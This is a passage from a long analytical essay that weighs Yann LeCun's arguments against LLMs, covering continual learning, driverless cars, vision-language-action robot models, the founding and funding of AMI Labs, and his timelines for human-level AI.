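This would be useful, but it is similar to what an LLM already has. Attention, the operation a transformer uses to retrieve information from its context, also matches queries to keys and averages the values. LeCun himself described transformers to Manyika as "stacks of associative memory modules". The design therefore raises the same questions about what to store, how to find it and what to throw away.

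LeCun returned to the subject in March 2026 in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, a paper with the cognitive scientist Emmanuel Dupoux and the computer vision researcher Jitendra Malik. The three write that AI models "learn essentially nothing" once deployed. LeCun told the Zürich audience that Dupoux had written most of the paper.

Dupoux and colleagues begin their argument with how children mix different ways of learning. A toddler with a new toy may watch another child use it, then try it, then watch again. They call learning from observation System A and learning from action System B. Observation teaches the child what is likely to happen, which leaves less to find out by trial and error, and action produces more informative things to observe. LLM training includes something like both, first predicting text and then reinforcement learning, but engineers choose the data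 and fix the order in advance, so the model does not switch between the two on its own.

The paper proposes a controller, System M, to make such decisions. It would monitor signals such as prediction errors and uncertainty, and use them to choose what to pay attention to, when to act and when to learn from stored memories. Animals seem to learn from stored memories during sleep, when their brains replay recent experiences. Replay can also mix old examples with new ones, which is the remedy for forgetting in the two-weight example.

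Dupoux and colleagues suggest evolving System M rather than having it learn during the system's lifetime. A set of numbers, acting as genes, would specify System M and the starting state of the other two systems. Each candidate would live a simulated life, and an outer process would adjust the numbers to produce candidates that learn better. This would be difficult because each life counts as only one data point, so the process would need millions of lives. Dupoux and colleagues call their proposal a blueprint, report no experiments with it, and think fully autonomous learning is "probably decades away".

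They also suggest tests of success. One would count how many attempts a system needs to learn a new video game, compared with a person. Another would measure how many hours of exposure it needs to learn a language as well as a child does. ARC-AGI-3, released about a week after the paper, is close to the first test. An LLM has since passed that test, at least for simple games. LLMs still fail the second badly, since they train on many thousands of times more words than a child hears.

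### Whether his own systems learn any better

So far, LeCun's systems have the limitation that the paper criticises. The paper lists V-JEPA among the System A methods, which learn from data that people have collected and can't choose what to look at next. The planners built on his ideas, V-JEPA 2-AC, DINO-WM and LeWorldModel, all stop learning before they start to plan.

Planning lets these systems pursue a new goal without new training, which meets half of LeCun's definition of intelligence, but not the half about learning. The robot on the slippery floor in the earlier example corrected its course after each move but never updated its model, so it would slide into the forbidden zone again the next day. Similarly, more attempts wouldn't have helped LeWorldModel when a new background colour made it fail.

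LeCun told Manyika that a future system should estimate how reliable its predictions are, try actions whose outcomes it is uncertain about, and correct its model when its predictions turn out to be wrong. He considers this a form of curiosity, like that of a baby who keeps dropping toys from a high chair. But a JEPA that makes a single prediction gives no measure of its uncertainty. For scientific problems with little data, LeCun suggests pretraining a general model and then fine-tuning it, which is also how LLMs are usually trained.

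A JEPA that kept learning would also face catastrophic forgetting, because it too is a neural network trained by gradient descent. Learning might also change its encoder, so that the same cup gets a different list of numbers. Old memories would then no longer match new observations, and a guardrail trained on the old lists may stop working. An LLM's written notes don't have this problem, since a new model can read an old model's notes.

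LeCun is right that today's models don't keep learning as people do, but many people who expect LLMs to lead to human-level AI agree with him on this. At the same Delhi summit, Demis Hassabis named continual learning as something current systems lack, although he expects large models like Gemini to be an important part of the eventual solution. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has suggested that this lack may not be a serious barrier, because broad training and a long context could largely make up for it.

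An employee who hears or reads 150 words a minute for 160 hours a month takes in roughly 1.4 million words, or two million tokens. Many current models accept around a million tokens, so their context could hold a couple of weeks of a new job, if the job consisted only of words. Ten years would take about 240 million tokens. At that length a model would need to condense what it had learned, either in notes or in its weights, and neither method yet works as well as a person's memory.

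## Cars and household robots as a test

In nearly every talk, including the one in Delhi, LeCun says that AI passes bar exams and wins mathematics olympiads, but no car learns to drive in 20 hours as a 17-year-old does, and no robot can do ordinary housework. According to Stellar Moments' *Yann LeCun* (2026), a summary of his January talk in Davos, he said a 10-year-old who has never cleared a dinner table or filled a dishwasher can do both at the first attempt because of a world model. He also used this example in Zürich.

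His other example is the house cat. In his ECCV keynote in September, he described how a cat bounces off walls and furniture to reach the top of a tall cupboard, according to 雷峰网's Chinese transcript, *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* (2026). He said engineers can build a robot with the physical ability to do this, but not one clever enough to do it by itself.

The roboticist Hans Moravec described this pattern, known as Moravec's paradox, in 1988. He observed that it is fairly easy to get a computer to play draughts as well as an adult, but very hard to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He argued that evolution has refined seeing and moving in animals over hundreds of millions of years, so people hardly notice using these skills, while abstract reasoning is recent and people find it difficult.

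The paradox is decades older than LLMs, so it can't be a fault of LLMs in particular. It may also come from a shortage of data rather than from the design LeCun blames. People have put trillions of words online but very few recordings of the joint movements and forces involved in wiping a table. Lorica (2026), in *I changed my mind about world models*, lists this shortage of physical experience among the main obstacles in robotics. More recordings should steadily improve today's robots if the shortage is the main problem, but the improvement should eventually stop if LeCun is right about the design.

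### What the comparison claims

LeCun's comparison mixes three claims. The first is that machines can't do these jobs at all, as when he said in Delhi, "we don't even have self-driving cars". The second is that machines can do them only with heavy engineering. In Zürich he called robotaxis "very heavily engineered", and Columbia Engineering quotes him as saying that existing autonomous vehicles "cheat". The third is that machines need far more practice than people, which is why he cites the 20 hours.

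Only the claim about practice fits his definition of intelligence as the ability to learn new skills quickly. He thinks engineers can solve any particular task with enough effort, "including things like self-driving", as he put it in Zürich. By that standard, a perfect driverless car would prove nothing about intelligence. He still cites the lack of one, though that doesn't prove much either. On 12 October he told reporters in Seoul that nobody had built a fully self-driving car or a robot that can do a task without training, according to 凤凰网.

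### Driverless cars in late 2026

LeCun usually says that "level 5" cars don't exist. The levels come from SAE International, an engineering association:

| Level | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brakes in an emergency | Drives |
| 1 | Controls steering or speed | Does the rest |
| 2 | Controls both | Watches the road all the time |
| 3 | Drives in certain conditions | Takes over when the car asks |
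| 4 | Drives within set areas and conditions | Nothing |
| 5 | Drives wherever and whenever a person could | Nothing |

He is right that no car has reached level 5. But Waymo, the driverless car company owned by Google's parent, has been carrying the public at level 4 since 2020. By November 2026 it was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June and found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The remark in Delhi that there are no self-driving cars was wrong, unless "self-driving" means level 5.

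The cars still have trouble with unusual situations. On 11 November, California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, but it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. It kept running on city streets. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one without a fix, as Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

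These incidents are better evidence for LeCun's claim than the absence of level 5 cars. A 17-year-old who had never seen police hold back traffic would probably guess what the police were doing and stay behind them. Still, the crash figures show that a car can handle some rare situations worse than a beginner would and be much safer than human drivers overall.

LeCun is also right about the engineering. At ECCV, he said that cars near level 4 depend on built-in design, including explicit world models, rather than on imitating huge amounts of human driving. Waymo's cars, for example, carry cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. They use detailed maps made in advance and can request advice from remote staff when a situation is confusing.

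Among Waymo's competitors, Baidu's Apollo Go also uses lidar and reached 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in China in autumn 2025. Tesla and the British company Wayve rely more on end-to-end learning, in which one network turns camera images into driving decisions and learns mostly from recordings of human drivers. LeCun mentioned Wayve at ECCV as an example of this approach and said it was not yet good enough. At the start of 2026, Tesla's private customers still had to supervise their cars.

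Language models play a fairly small part in all this. Waymo said in December 2025 that its driving system includes a vision-language model, adapted from Google's Gemini, to interpret rare scenes such as a burning vehicle. A separate part combines camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions. In February 2026 Waymo introduced a simulator based on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's video-generating world model, to produce scenes its cars have almost never encountered, such as a tornado. So a leading driverless car company uses a learned world model, but it is a generative one, which LeCun advises against. Waymo uses it to train and test its cars, whereas LeCun wants a car to use its world model before each decision.

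### Twenty hours of practice

Twenty hours is a low estimate for how long a person takes to learn to drive. France requires at least that many hours of lessons for a manual car. In Britain, the government's driving agency says learners need an average of 45 hours of lessons and 22 hours of private practice. New drivers also aren't very good. In the United States, drivers aged 16 to 19 have nearly three times as many fatal crashes per mile as older drivers.

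The gap is still enormous. A learner who averages 30 miles an hour covers 600 miles in 20 hours, or about 2,000 miles in the British total of 67 hours. Waymo's cars have driven 270 million miles without a human driver, which is 450,000 times the 600-mile figure, and its software has driven billions more in simulation. Not all of those miles served as training, and Waymo aims for a higher standard than passing a driving test. But nobody has produced a safe driver by giving 20 hours of practice to a general AI system that had never controlled a car.

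The learner brings 17 years of other experience, so a fair comparison would let the machine train on other things first and count only its practice on the new task. Most leading robot developers now train their machines this way, and many start from a language model.

### From a camera image to a movement

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot controller that usually grows out of a language model that can also read images. It works in a loop:

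1. A vision encoder cuts each camera image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. An image of 224 × 224 pixels makes 256 patches, each 14 pixels wide.
2. The software turns an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink" into tokens, and adds the current positions of the robot's joints.
3. The language model processes all of this together, so it can connect the word "cup" with the patches that show one.
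4. The model outputs a movement.
5. The robot carries it out, takes new pictures and starts again.

Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, represented movements as tokens. The researchers divided the range of each kind of movement, such as left or right, into 256 steps, and the model chose one step for each. If the hand can move up to five centimetres either way, a step is about 0.4 millimetres. Many newer models add a second network, called an action expert. In π0, which the American company Physical Intelligence introduced in 2024, this network starts from random numbers and refines them in ten rounds into a smooth sequence of 50 movements, which can last about a second.

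The model learns to move mainly by behaviour cloning. People operate the robot by remote control, and training adjusts the network until, given the same camera images, it outputs nearly the same movements as the operator. A well-known weakness of this method is that a small error can leave the robot in a situation the recordings don't cover. For example, a skilled operator rarely knocks a cup over, so the recordings contain few examples of what to do afterwards.

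Starting from a language model helps because the robot can use knowledge that isn't in the recordings. Welch Labs' *Yann LeCun's $1B Bet Against LLMs [Part 2]* (2026), a video that includes an interview with LeCun, gives the example of RT-2 moving a Coke can to a picture of Taylor Swift. No operator had demonstrated anything to do with Swift. The model had learned what she looks like from the web and had used the robot recordings to learn how to move objects. In more than 6,000 trials, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time in situations it hadn't seen, compared with 32% for its predecessor, which did not start from a language model. When the researchers trained the RT-2 design from scratch on robot data alone, it did very badly.

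### Chores in unfamiliar places

In 2025 Physical Intelligence tested an improved model, π0.5, by having robots tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. That data included about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots, along with recordings from other robots and material from the web. The model did better in new locations as the company added more locations to the training data. With about 100, it did nearly as well as a model trained on data from the test location.

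Its successor, π0.7, came out in April 2026 and can do some tasks without demonstrations of them. Welch Labs gives the examples of putting plastic containers into a microwave and taking them out, replacing a roll of paper towels, and loading and unloading an air fryer. Physical Intelligence also had π0.7 fold shirts with a pair of industrial arms, though the model's training data had no examples of those arms folding laundry. It succeeded about 80% of the time, roughly the same as experienced human operators folding shirts with those arms for the first time.

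The air fryer example shows how much such results depend on the people giving the instructions. A researcher at the company told TechCrunch that the robot succeeded only 5% of the time in an early test, and 95% of the time after the team spent half an hour improving its explanation of the task. That is very quick, but the people did much of the learning by finding out which words worked. A 10-year-old would also need some explanation, but probably not half an hour of rewording.

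The company Generalist has used far more data, roughly 500,000 hours of recordings from devices that people wore while doing everyday tasks, according to Gamble in *AI for the Real World*. In April 2026 Generalist reported that its model GEN-1 averaged 99% success on manual jobs such as folding boxes and servicing robot vacuum cleaners, with about one hour of robot data for each. That is less practice than LeCun's 17-year-old needs to learn to drive, but these were single jobs that the robot repeated at a workstation, and driving a car or running a kitchen involves many more situations.

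GEN-1 also began with about five times as much experience as a 17-year-old, who has been awake for something like 95,000 hours. That gap is much smaller than the one for an LLM, since the text used to train an LLM would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. If robots can learn new jobs in an hour after roughly one human lifetime of recordings, the amount of data they need no longer looks unattainable.

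Whole chores are much harder. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, teams competed to get a simulated robot through 50 household activities, many of which took several minutes and required moving between rooms. They could train on 10,000 demonstrations, totaling about 1,200 hours. The winning team adapted π0.5 and scored 26%, including credit for partly finished tasks. The model had trained on the same activities, but with different objects and starting positions. The result is a year old and today's models would probably do better, but it shows that a robot can be good at a single step, such as picking up plates, and still fail at a whole chore, such as clearing a table.

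Household robots have the same problem. When the robotics company 1X began taking orders for its humanoid NEO in October 2025, it planned to have remote operators guide the robot through chores it couldn't yet do alone. This suggests that the main obstacle, at least for those chores, is control rather than the body. If a person can load a dishwasher through the robot's cameras and hands, the robot lacks only a good enough controller, the same conclusion LeCun draws from the cat.

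### Whether these models are "doomed"

When Welch Labs asked LeCun whether JEPA-based systems would overtake VLAs, he said, "Oh, absolutely," and called VLAs "doomed". He said they "basically don't work really well" and are "completely helpless" in slightly new situations. In Davos he compared them to the expert systems of the 1980s, programs that applied rules written by specialists. Those systems were useful, but writing enough rules for every situation cost too much.

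His first objection is to behaviour cloning. Nobody can record every variation of every chore, so he thinks VLAs will work only for a few tasks that don't vary much. Gamble, whose firm has invested in AMI Labs, adds that what these models learn tends to be tied to one robot's body, and that recordings of remote-controlled robots are limited by the number of robots and skilled operators.

The results from 2026 count against "completely helpless", because a helpless model couldn't use an air fryer without demonstrations or fold shirts with unfamiliar arms. The shirt folding also shows that skills can carry over from one body to another. But LeCun is right that the ability is limited. Welch Labs notes that the training data contained similar tasks, and that the robots will probably fail at anything too different. Wang Xingxing, who founded the Chinese robot maker Unitree and has a strong interest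 in selling robots, still told a conference in August that poor generalisation is the field's biggest bottleneck, according to the Chinese newspaper 文汇报's *李飞飞、杨立昆纷纷入局* (2026).

Developers are also finding ways around the shortage of robot demonstrations. Le Fil Robotique's *PhysBrain 1.5* (2026) describes a model whose initial training used only videos of people handling objects, which are plentiful. LeCun's own approach may have the same problem. He told Welch Labs that a planner with several levels would probably have to train on "semi-expert" recordings, because random movements don't teach a system anything about high-level actions. Such recordings wouldn't have to show every task, but someone would have to collect them.

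His other objection is that VLAs act without predicting the consequences. This is true of the basic design, which goes straight from images to movements, but the robots can still do things that appear to need foresight. In one demonstration, a Physical Intelligence robot passes a key back and forth between its two grippers until the key is in the right position to open a lock. Welch Labs points out that people can't see or control any planning inside the network, which is a serious drawback for a robot near children or knives.

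*Position* (Chen, Manchester and Chen, 2026) goes further and argues that nobody can verify that VLAs reason about physics at all, even though their benchmark scores are improving rapidly. A robot that puts a cup upright on a shelf may understand balance, or it may only be copying operators who always put cups upright. One test would be to give it a cup with a rounded base and see whether it looks for something to lean the cup against.

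Some newer models do predict what will happen. PhysBrain 1.5 produces text answers, hand movements and future states of the scene, all by predicting the next token. π0.7 can use images from a separate generative model that show how the scene should look a little later. Gamble reports that 1X's system predicts video of what should happen next, and a second model turns the prediction into movements. These systems predict, as LeCun says they should, but use the generative methods he rejects. If they succeed, he will have been right that robots need world models but wrong to rule out generative ones.

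Developers of learned robot controllers are more optimistic than LeCun. Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild AI, told Fortune (2026) that robots can now learn from data instead of following rules written by engineers. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder expects robots to develop as LLMs did, first imitating people on a huge scale and then improving through reinforcement learning in simulation. LeCun objected in Davos that a car learning from scratch through reinforcement learning would have to drive off a cliff thousands of times. But in Vedder's plan, the robot would already have learned from people before reinforcement learning began, and it would make its mistakes in simulation.

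In Davos, LeCun also said that "absolutely none" of the companies building humanoid robots knew how to make them smart enough to be useful. The robots' acrobatics don't contradict this. As he explained in Zürich, a kung fu routine only requires equations for the robot's own body, which engineers can write down, but they can't do the same for everything the robot might touch. Stellar Moments points out that his statement is easy to test, because it would be wrong if VLAs learn to generalise well in the next couple of years. The 2026 results are a step in that direction, though no company has yet shown a robot that can do the housework in an ordinary home without help.

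### What robots can show about language models

Most of LeCun's evidence here isn't about language models. The car companies with millions of hours of recordings were training networks to imitate drivers, so their difficulties show the limits of imitation. A robot that drops a glass may have a bad camera or too few recordings of glasses, while the language model inside it may be working well. The most direct evidence about language models comes from RT-2, where starting from a language model roughly doubled the success rate in unfamiliar situations. That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models are a distraction, though it doesn't show that they are enough for a household robot.

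LLMs could also contribute without controlling the robot. Lorica asks what would happen if AI did the engineering that a robot needs. Engineers now have to combine separate systems for perception, grasping, planning and recovering from mistakes for each new job, which makes many jobs in warehouses and food processing too expensive to automate. LLMs are already good at writing code. If an AI agent could build and test the software for a new job overnight, LeCun could still say that the robot was heavily engineered, but it would be odd to count that as a failure of AI when an AI had done the engineering.

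If a robot built on a language model learned new chores about as quickly as a child, that would be strong evidence against LeCun. To compare a robot with the 10-year-old, researchers could take it to 20 homes it had never seen, ask it once to clear the table and fill the dishwasher, and count how often it finished without help. It would be fair to train the robot on other people's kitchens, since the child has seen kitchens too. A VLA that finished in most of the homes would refute the claim that such models are helpless in new situations, regardless of how the network did it.

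If VLAs keep failing that test for years, LeCun's criticism of them will look stronger, but that won't necessarily support his alternative, because a shortage of recordings, clumsy hands and a poor sense of touch would hold back any controller. So far, JEPA-based robots are well behind VLAs. In Welch Labs' comparison, a JEPA-based robot takes 60 seconds to move a cup off a platform, while Physical Intelligence's robot peels a courgette and takes out the rubbish. Adding a second level of planning recently let a JEPA system look 15 steps ahead instead of five when pushing a block, but filling a dishwasher takes far more steps.

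## AMI Labs, the company built on the claim

LeCun founded Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs) in Paris in December 2025, as he was leaving Meta, to build the kind of world model he describes in his talks. He now has about a billion dollars for the work.

### Leaving Meta

Sources date LeCun's move from Meta to AMI Labs to November 2025, the end of 2025 or January 2026, because it happened in stages. On 11 November, Smith (2025) reported in *The rise of Yann LeCun, the 65-year-old NYU professor* that LeCun had told colleagues he planned to leave. Dina (2026) writes in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he told Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in November. On 19 November he announced his departure in a public post and in a memo to staff, which Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025) describes, and said in both that he would stay until the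 end of the year. He founded the company on 15 December. Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong* puts the launch in January, and the company dates its "official launch" to 10 March 2026, when it announced its funding.

In a friendly public post, LeCun thanked Zuckerberg and other executives for supporting his research, according to Engadget's *Meta's Chief AI Scientist is leaving the company after 12 years*. He said some uses of the research overlapped with Meta's business but many did not, so it would have more impact in an independent company. On 4 December he added that Zuckerberg "really likes" the project and that both men had come to see how far its uses went beyond Meta's core interests (Dow Jones' *Meta Is a Partner, Not an Investor in AMI* (2025)).

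A month later he gave the Financial Times a less friendly account, which The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* summarises. LeCun said the published test results for Llama 4, the language model Meta released in April 2025, "were fudged a little bit", because the team had used different versions of the model for different tests. He said Zuckerberg then lost confidence in everyone involved.

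In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. It also hired Scale's 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new unit, Superintelligence Labs. LeCun, who had founded Meta's research lab, FAIR, and had long been the company's chief AI scientist, now had to report to Wang (AFP's *Meta Chief AI Scientist Yann LeCun Leaving For Startup* (2025)). That autumn Meta cut about 600 AI jobs, some at FAIR. Engadget cites a Bloomberg report that LeCun had trouble getting resources while Meta concentrated on catching up with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

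LeCun told the Financial Times that Wang was "inexperienced" in research, that Meta's new recruits were "completely LLM-pilled", and that staying had become "politically difficult". He also said that some people at Meta would like him to stop telling the world that LLMs "basically are a dead end when it comes to superintelligence". Six months earlier he had complained that "dead end" was a soundbite, but here he used the phrase himself, again with a qualification.

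The two accounts are compatible. A company that urgently needs a competitive chatbot has little use for research that may produce useful results in five years, even if its chief executive likes it.

Meta has said very little about this in public. It did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's request for comment on the day of the announcement, according to Newsday. LeCun's memo said that Meta would be a partner of the new company and "will have access to its innovations", The Edge Singapore reported, but Meta did not invest. Zuckerberg's view of the project is known mainly from LeCun, who was looking for investors at the time and so had an obvious reason to describe the parting as amicable.

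Semafor's *AI 'godfather' LeCun slights Meta's superintelligence chief Wang* (2026) argues that it hardly matters to Meta whether LLMs lead to superintelligence, because every large technology company now has to be good at them. Five months later, Ars Technica's *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* (2026), drawing on interviews with current and former staff, reported that Wang had begun to get results despite early research problems and criticism of his inexperience. Those results included Muse Spark, Meta's most credible model up to then. LeCun's low opinion of Wang therefore looks too harsh as a guide to what Meta could release, but a better chatbot from Meta doesn't settle whether LLMs can reach human level.

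### The people and the money

LeCun is AMI's executive chairman. He told the Financial Times that he was "too disorganized" and "too old" to be chief executive, and gave that job to Alexandre LeBrun, a French entrepreneur. LeBrun had worked under LeCun at Facebook after it bought LeBrun's company Wit.ai, and later founded Nabla, whose software writes up doctors' consultations.

Many of the company's staff came from Meta. Mike Rabbat, the vice president for world models, worked on I-JEPA and V-JEPA 2 there. Laurent Solly, the chief operating officer, was a senior Meta executive in Europe. French Tech Journal lists other former Meta researchers on the staff, including Matthew Muckley, who helped make V-JEPA 2.1. Saining Xie, the chief science officer, is a more surprising choice because he co-invented the diffusion transformer, a design behind many of the video generators that LeCun says are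 not world models.

The company has offices in Paris, New York, Montreal and Singapore, but none in Silicon Valley, which LeCun considers too focused on generative models for this kind of work.

AMI Labs' *Official launch* (2026) announced that the company had raised $1.03 billion, or about €890 million. This seed round, the first substantial money a start-up takes from investors, was the largest that any European start-up had raised. Five investors led it: Cathay Innovation, Greycroft, Hiro Capital, HV Capital and Bezos Expeditions, which invests Jeff Bezos's money. Nvidia, Samsung, Toyota's venture fund and the Singapore state investor Temasek also took part, as did the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the inventor of the web, Tim Berners-Lee.

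Reports usually give the company's value as $3.5 billion. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) specifies that this excludes the money raised. Including it, the company was worth about $4.5 billion, and the investors would own roughly 23% if all their money bought new shares. Fortune (2025) had reported talks at about the same valuation in December, before the company launched. Investors were therefore valuing only LeCun's reputation, his team and his argument.

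A billion dollars is a lot for a research group but not for a leading AI lab. It is about a fourteenth of what Meta invested in Scale, and equals ten of the $100 million offers Meta reportedly made to individual researchers. Spread over five years, it comes to about $200 million a year for salaries, computers and everything else.

### What AMI plans to build

On its website, AMI Labs describes the design LeCun proposed at Meta, a JEPA-style world model that an AI agent uses to plan within guardrails. The Decoder reports that the work builds on V-JEPA. LeCun already used the name AMI for this research at Meta. In a February 2025 talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said that he and his colleagues pronounce it like *ami*, the French word for friend.

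The intended customers are in industrial process control, automation, wearable devices, robotics and healthcare. Process control is the best fit, because chemical plants already use hand-written models to plan and their guardrails are fairly easy to specify. Their engineers would only have to replace the hand-written model with a learned one. Wearable devices are presumably among the uses that overlap with Meta's business, since Meta sells smart glasses.

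Nabla, the first partner, is a less obvious choice. Its main product turns conversations into medical notes, a language task that LLMs are good at. A world model might help Nabla predict how a patient would respond to a treatment, but that would be a very different product with much stricter safety requirements. According to Built In, Nabla got preferential access to AMI's future technology in return for supporting LeBrun's move. An agreement with the chief executive's previous company is weak evidence that anyone else wants to buy AMI's technology.

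LeCun told the Financial Times at the start of January 2026 that early "baby" versions should be ready within a year and full-scale systems a few years after that, though he said there might be "an obstacle we're not seeing yet". That puts the first versions around the end of 2026. A product to sell is further off, perhaps five years from the launch. This is longer than investors usually expect to wait, but it is consistent with LeCun's admission in Zürich that hierarchical planning, which most of these customers would eventually need, is still unsolved.

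### What it has shown so far

As of early December 2026, AMI does not appear to have released a model or a product under its own name. In June, its website's updates page had only one entry, the funding announcement. World Labs, which also raised money to build world models, had introduced its Atlas model by September. That month, TechCrunch reported that companies working on world models disclose little, so AMI is not unusual.

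Researchers connected with the company have published a good deal, but it is hard to tell how much of it is AMI's work. French Tech Journal's guide to the company features LeWorldModel, the small planner from March. LeCun co-wrote that paper, but he is also a professor at New York University and works with academics elsewhere, so his name on a paper doesn't make it a company result. V-JEPA 2.1, also released in March, began at Meta.

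Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) treats preprints from "his circle" in late May as the sharpest technical test of the company so far. According to its headline, they "prove the JEPA target" and show that current models are still brittle. This description fits two papers LeCun co-wrote that month, the LeJEPA theorem and the stable-worldmodel tests. "Prove" is too strong for the theorem, which holds only under narrow assumptions. The finding about brittleness is sound. A new background colour can make a planner fail, which is a weakness for a company that hopes to sell planners, and LeCun and his colleagues deserve credit for publishing the result.

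AMI has promised to keep publishing its research and to release code as open source. If it does, outsiders can run its models on the tests that LeWorldModel failed and compare them on real robots with the controllers LeCun calls doomed. If AMI starts keeping its best work secret, as the LLM companies do, outsiders will have to rely much more on what it chooses to demonstrate.

### Who gains from which answer

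LeCun had a financial interest in his claim when he made it in Delhi, because it was also his argument to investors for why the world needed his company. Fortune had reported his fundraising talks in December. In January he had told the Financial Times and The New York Times that the industry was heading for a dead end. AMI announced the billion dollars less than three weeks after his two appearances in Delhi.

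The companies developing LLMs have far more money at stake than AMI. O'Brien (2026), in *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*, writes that investors are committing trillions of dollars to leading developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Even one trillion is nearly a thousand times what AMI has raised. If investors came to believe that LLMs could never do most of what people do, those companies would be worth much less, and so would the shares of the employees who make many of the optimistic forecasts.

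LeCun doubted LLMs before he had a company to fund, so the need for funding doesn't explain his view. He published his alternative design in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out, and criticised LLMs in public while Meta, then his employer, was spending heavily on Llama. His opinion was inconvenient for Meta and, by his own account, made his position there harder. This is good evidence that he is sincere, but not that he is right, since he has also spent about 15 years on world models and has a reputation to defend. Some of the people who now run LLM companies were likewise convinced that language models would achieve a lot when there was little money in saying so.

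AMI's funding does not show that its investors agree with LeCun. Suppose an investor thinks AMI has only a 5% chance of succeeding and that its shares will otherwise be worthless. Buying in at a $4.5 billion valuation would still break even, on average, if success would make the company worth $90 billion. Many investors also fund both approaches. Nvidia sells chips to LLM companies and has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, so it does well if either approach works.

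The companies' profits over the next few years may not show who was right about LLMs. AMI might earn a fortune from factory control systems even if an LLM reaches human-level AI, because a factory needs only a reliable model of its own machinery. OpenAI and Anthropic might become hugely profitable by selling coding software but get no closer to a household robot.

The term "world model" now helps companies raise money. LeCun said on a podcast this year that it was "quickly becoming a buzzword", and O'Brien quotes Fei-Fei Li of World Labs calling it one of the "most overloaded terms in AI today". O'Brien also describes Louis Castricato, who gave up a doctorate on language models at Brown University to found a world-model company, Overworld. Castricato thinks that fundamental research on LLMs is over and "now it's just applications". His decision to give up eight years of work on LLMs is stronger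 evidence for LeCun's claim than an investor's funding is, but like LeCun, he now has a company to promote.

Financial interests matter most when outsiders can't check the work, and outsiders can't yet try anything AMI has built. By LeCun's account, Meta's team made Llama 4 look better than it was by choosing which version to run on each test, and people outside the company noticed almost immediately because they could try the model themselves.

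## How far off human-level AI is

LeCun is sure that human-level AI will come. "We will have superintelligence, no doubt. But not through LLMs," he told a conference near Delhi on the weekend after the summit, according to ThePrint's *Why 'Godfather of AI' Yann LeCun isn't worried about LLMs developing superintelligence* (2026). He disagrees with the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic about how and when it will arrive, but his timeline is closer to that of much of the field than his reputation suggests.

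### LeCun's forecasts

LeCun's forecasts are hard to compare because they concern different events. Some are about when human-level AI will arrive, while others are about when researchers will be on the right path to it or when a new design will replace LLMs.

| When he spoke | What he forecast | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | AI that learns from video, remembers, reasons and plans will take at least a decade, probably much longer | 2034 or later |
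| January 2025 | A new kind of AI design will emerge within three to five years | 2028 to 2030 |
| July 2025 | It will take at least five years to be on a good path to human level, and perhaps ten or more | 2030 at the earliest |
| February 2026 | Superhuman AI may come in the lifetime of some of the audience, "possibly not in mine", and not within two years | After February 2028 |
| April 2026 | At best, researchers will be on a good path within five years | 2031 |
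| May 2026 (reported) | LLMs will be obsolete for most uses within five years | 2031 |

In July 2025, according to Digital Watch's transcript, LeCun said machines might match or surpass people in nearly every domain "possibly within the next decade". He then gave five years as the shortest time he could imagine for "at least being on a good path", which is well short of reaching human-level AI. The summary above the transcript merges these remarks into a forecast of human-level AI in five to ten years, which he didn't make. He was clearer in April 2026. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that in five years we might at best be on that path, "but not yet at human intelligence".

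LeCun's forecasts don't contradict one another, partly because they are so broad. "Possibly not in mine", his remark about his own lifetime, sounds more pessimistic than the others, but it would fit an arrival in 2036 or in 2060. He was 65 in February, and a Frenchman of that age lives about another 20 years on average. Digital Watch reports that in the same conversation he said we are "still very far from that", then corrected himself, saying that we're "not very far" and can see the end of the tunnel. His firmest forecast is that there will be no superintelligent systems within two years, which can be checked in February 2028.

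His best-case date has moved later, though, from mid-2030 when he spoke in July 2025 to spring 2031 when he spoke nine months later. His forecast about replacing LLMs has also moved. In January 2025 he told a Davos audience to expect the new design in three to five years (World Economic Forum's *Debating Technology*), and TechCrunch reported him saying there that within five years nobody in their right mind would use LLMs as the main part of an AI system. Sixteen months later he reportedly still gave LLMs five years. A forecast that always stays five years ahead can't be proved wrong, although these examples aren't enough to show that he makes a habit of this.

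LeCun's statements from this autumn give no date for human-level AI. On 12 October he told an audience in Seoul that the next breakthrough would not come from LLMs, according to 凤凰网. Nam (2026), in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, reports his usual reason, that LLMs have a poor grasp of the physical world. iNews24 adds that he thinks current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity. IT之家's report of 30 November gives no date for human-level AI either. The mathematical results of October and November don't seem to have led him to name a nearer date.

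LeCun's forecasts of human-level AI can't be judged yet because none has come due. He has been wrong about what LLMs could learn, for example that an object on a table moves when the table is pushed. He also said in Davos in January 2025 that "nobody knows how to do" agentic AI. Two months later, METR was measuring the length of software tasks that AI agents could complete. He may have meant only agents that plan with a world model, since he went on to call that the proper way to do it.

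### Seventy years of wrong predictions

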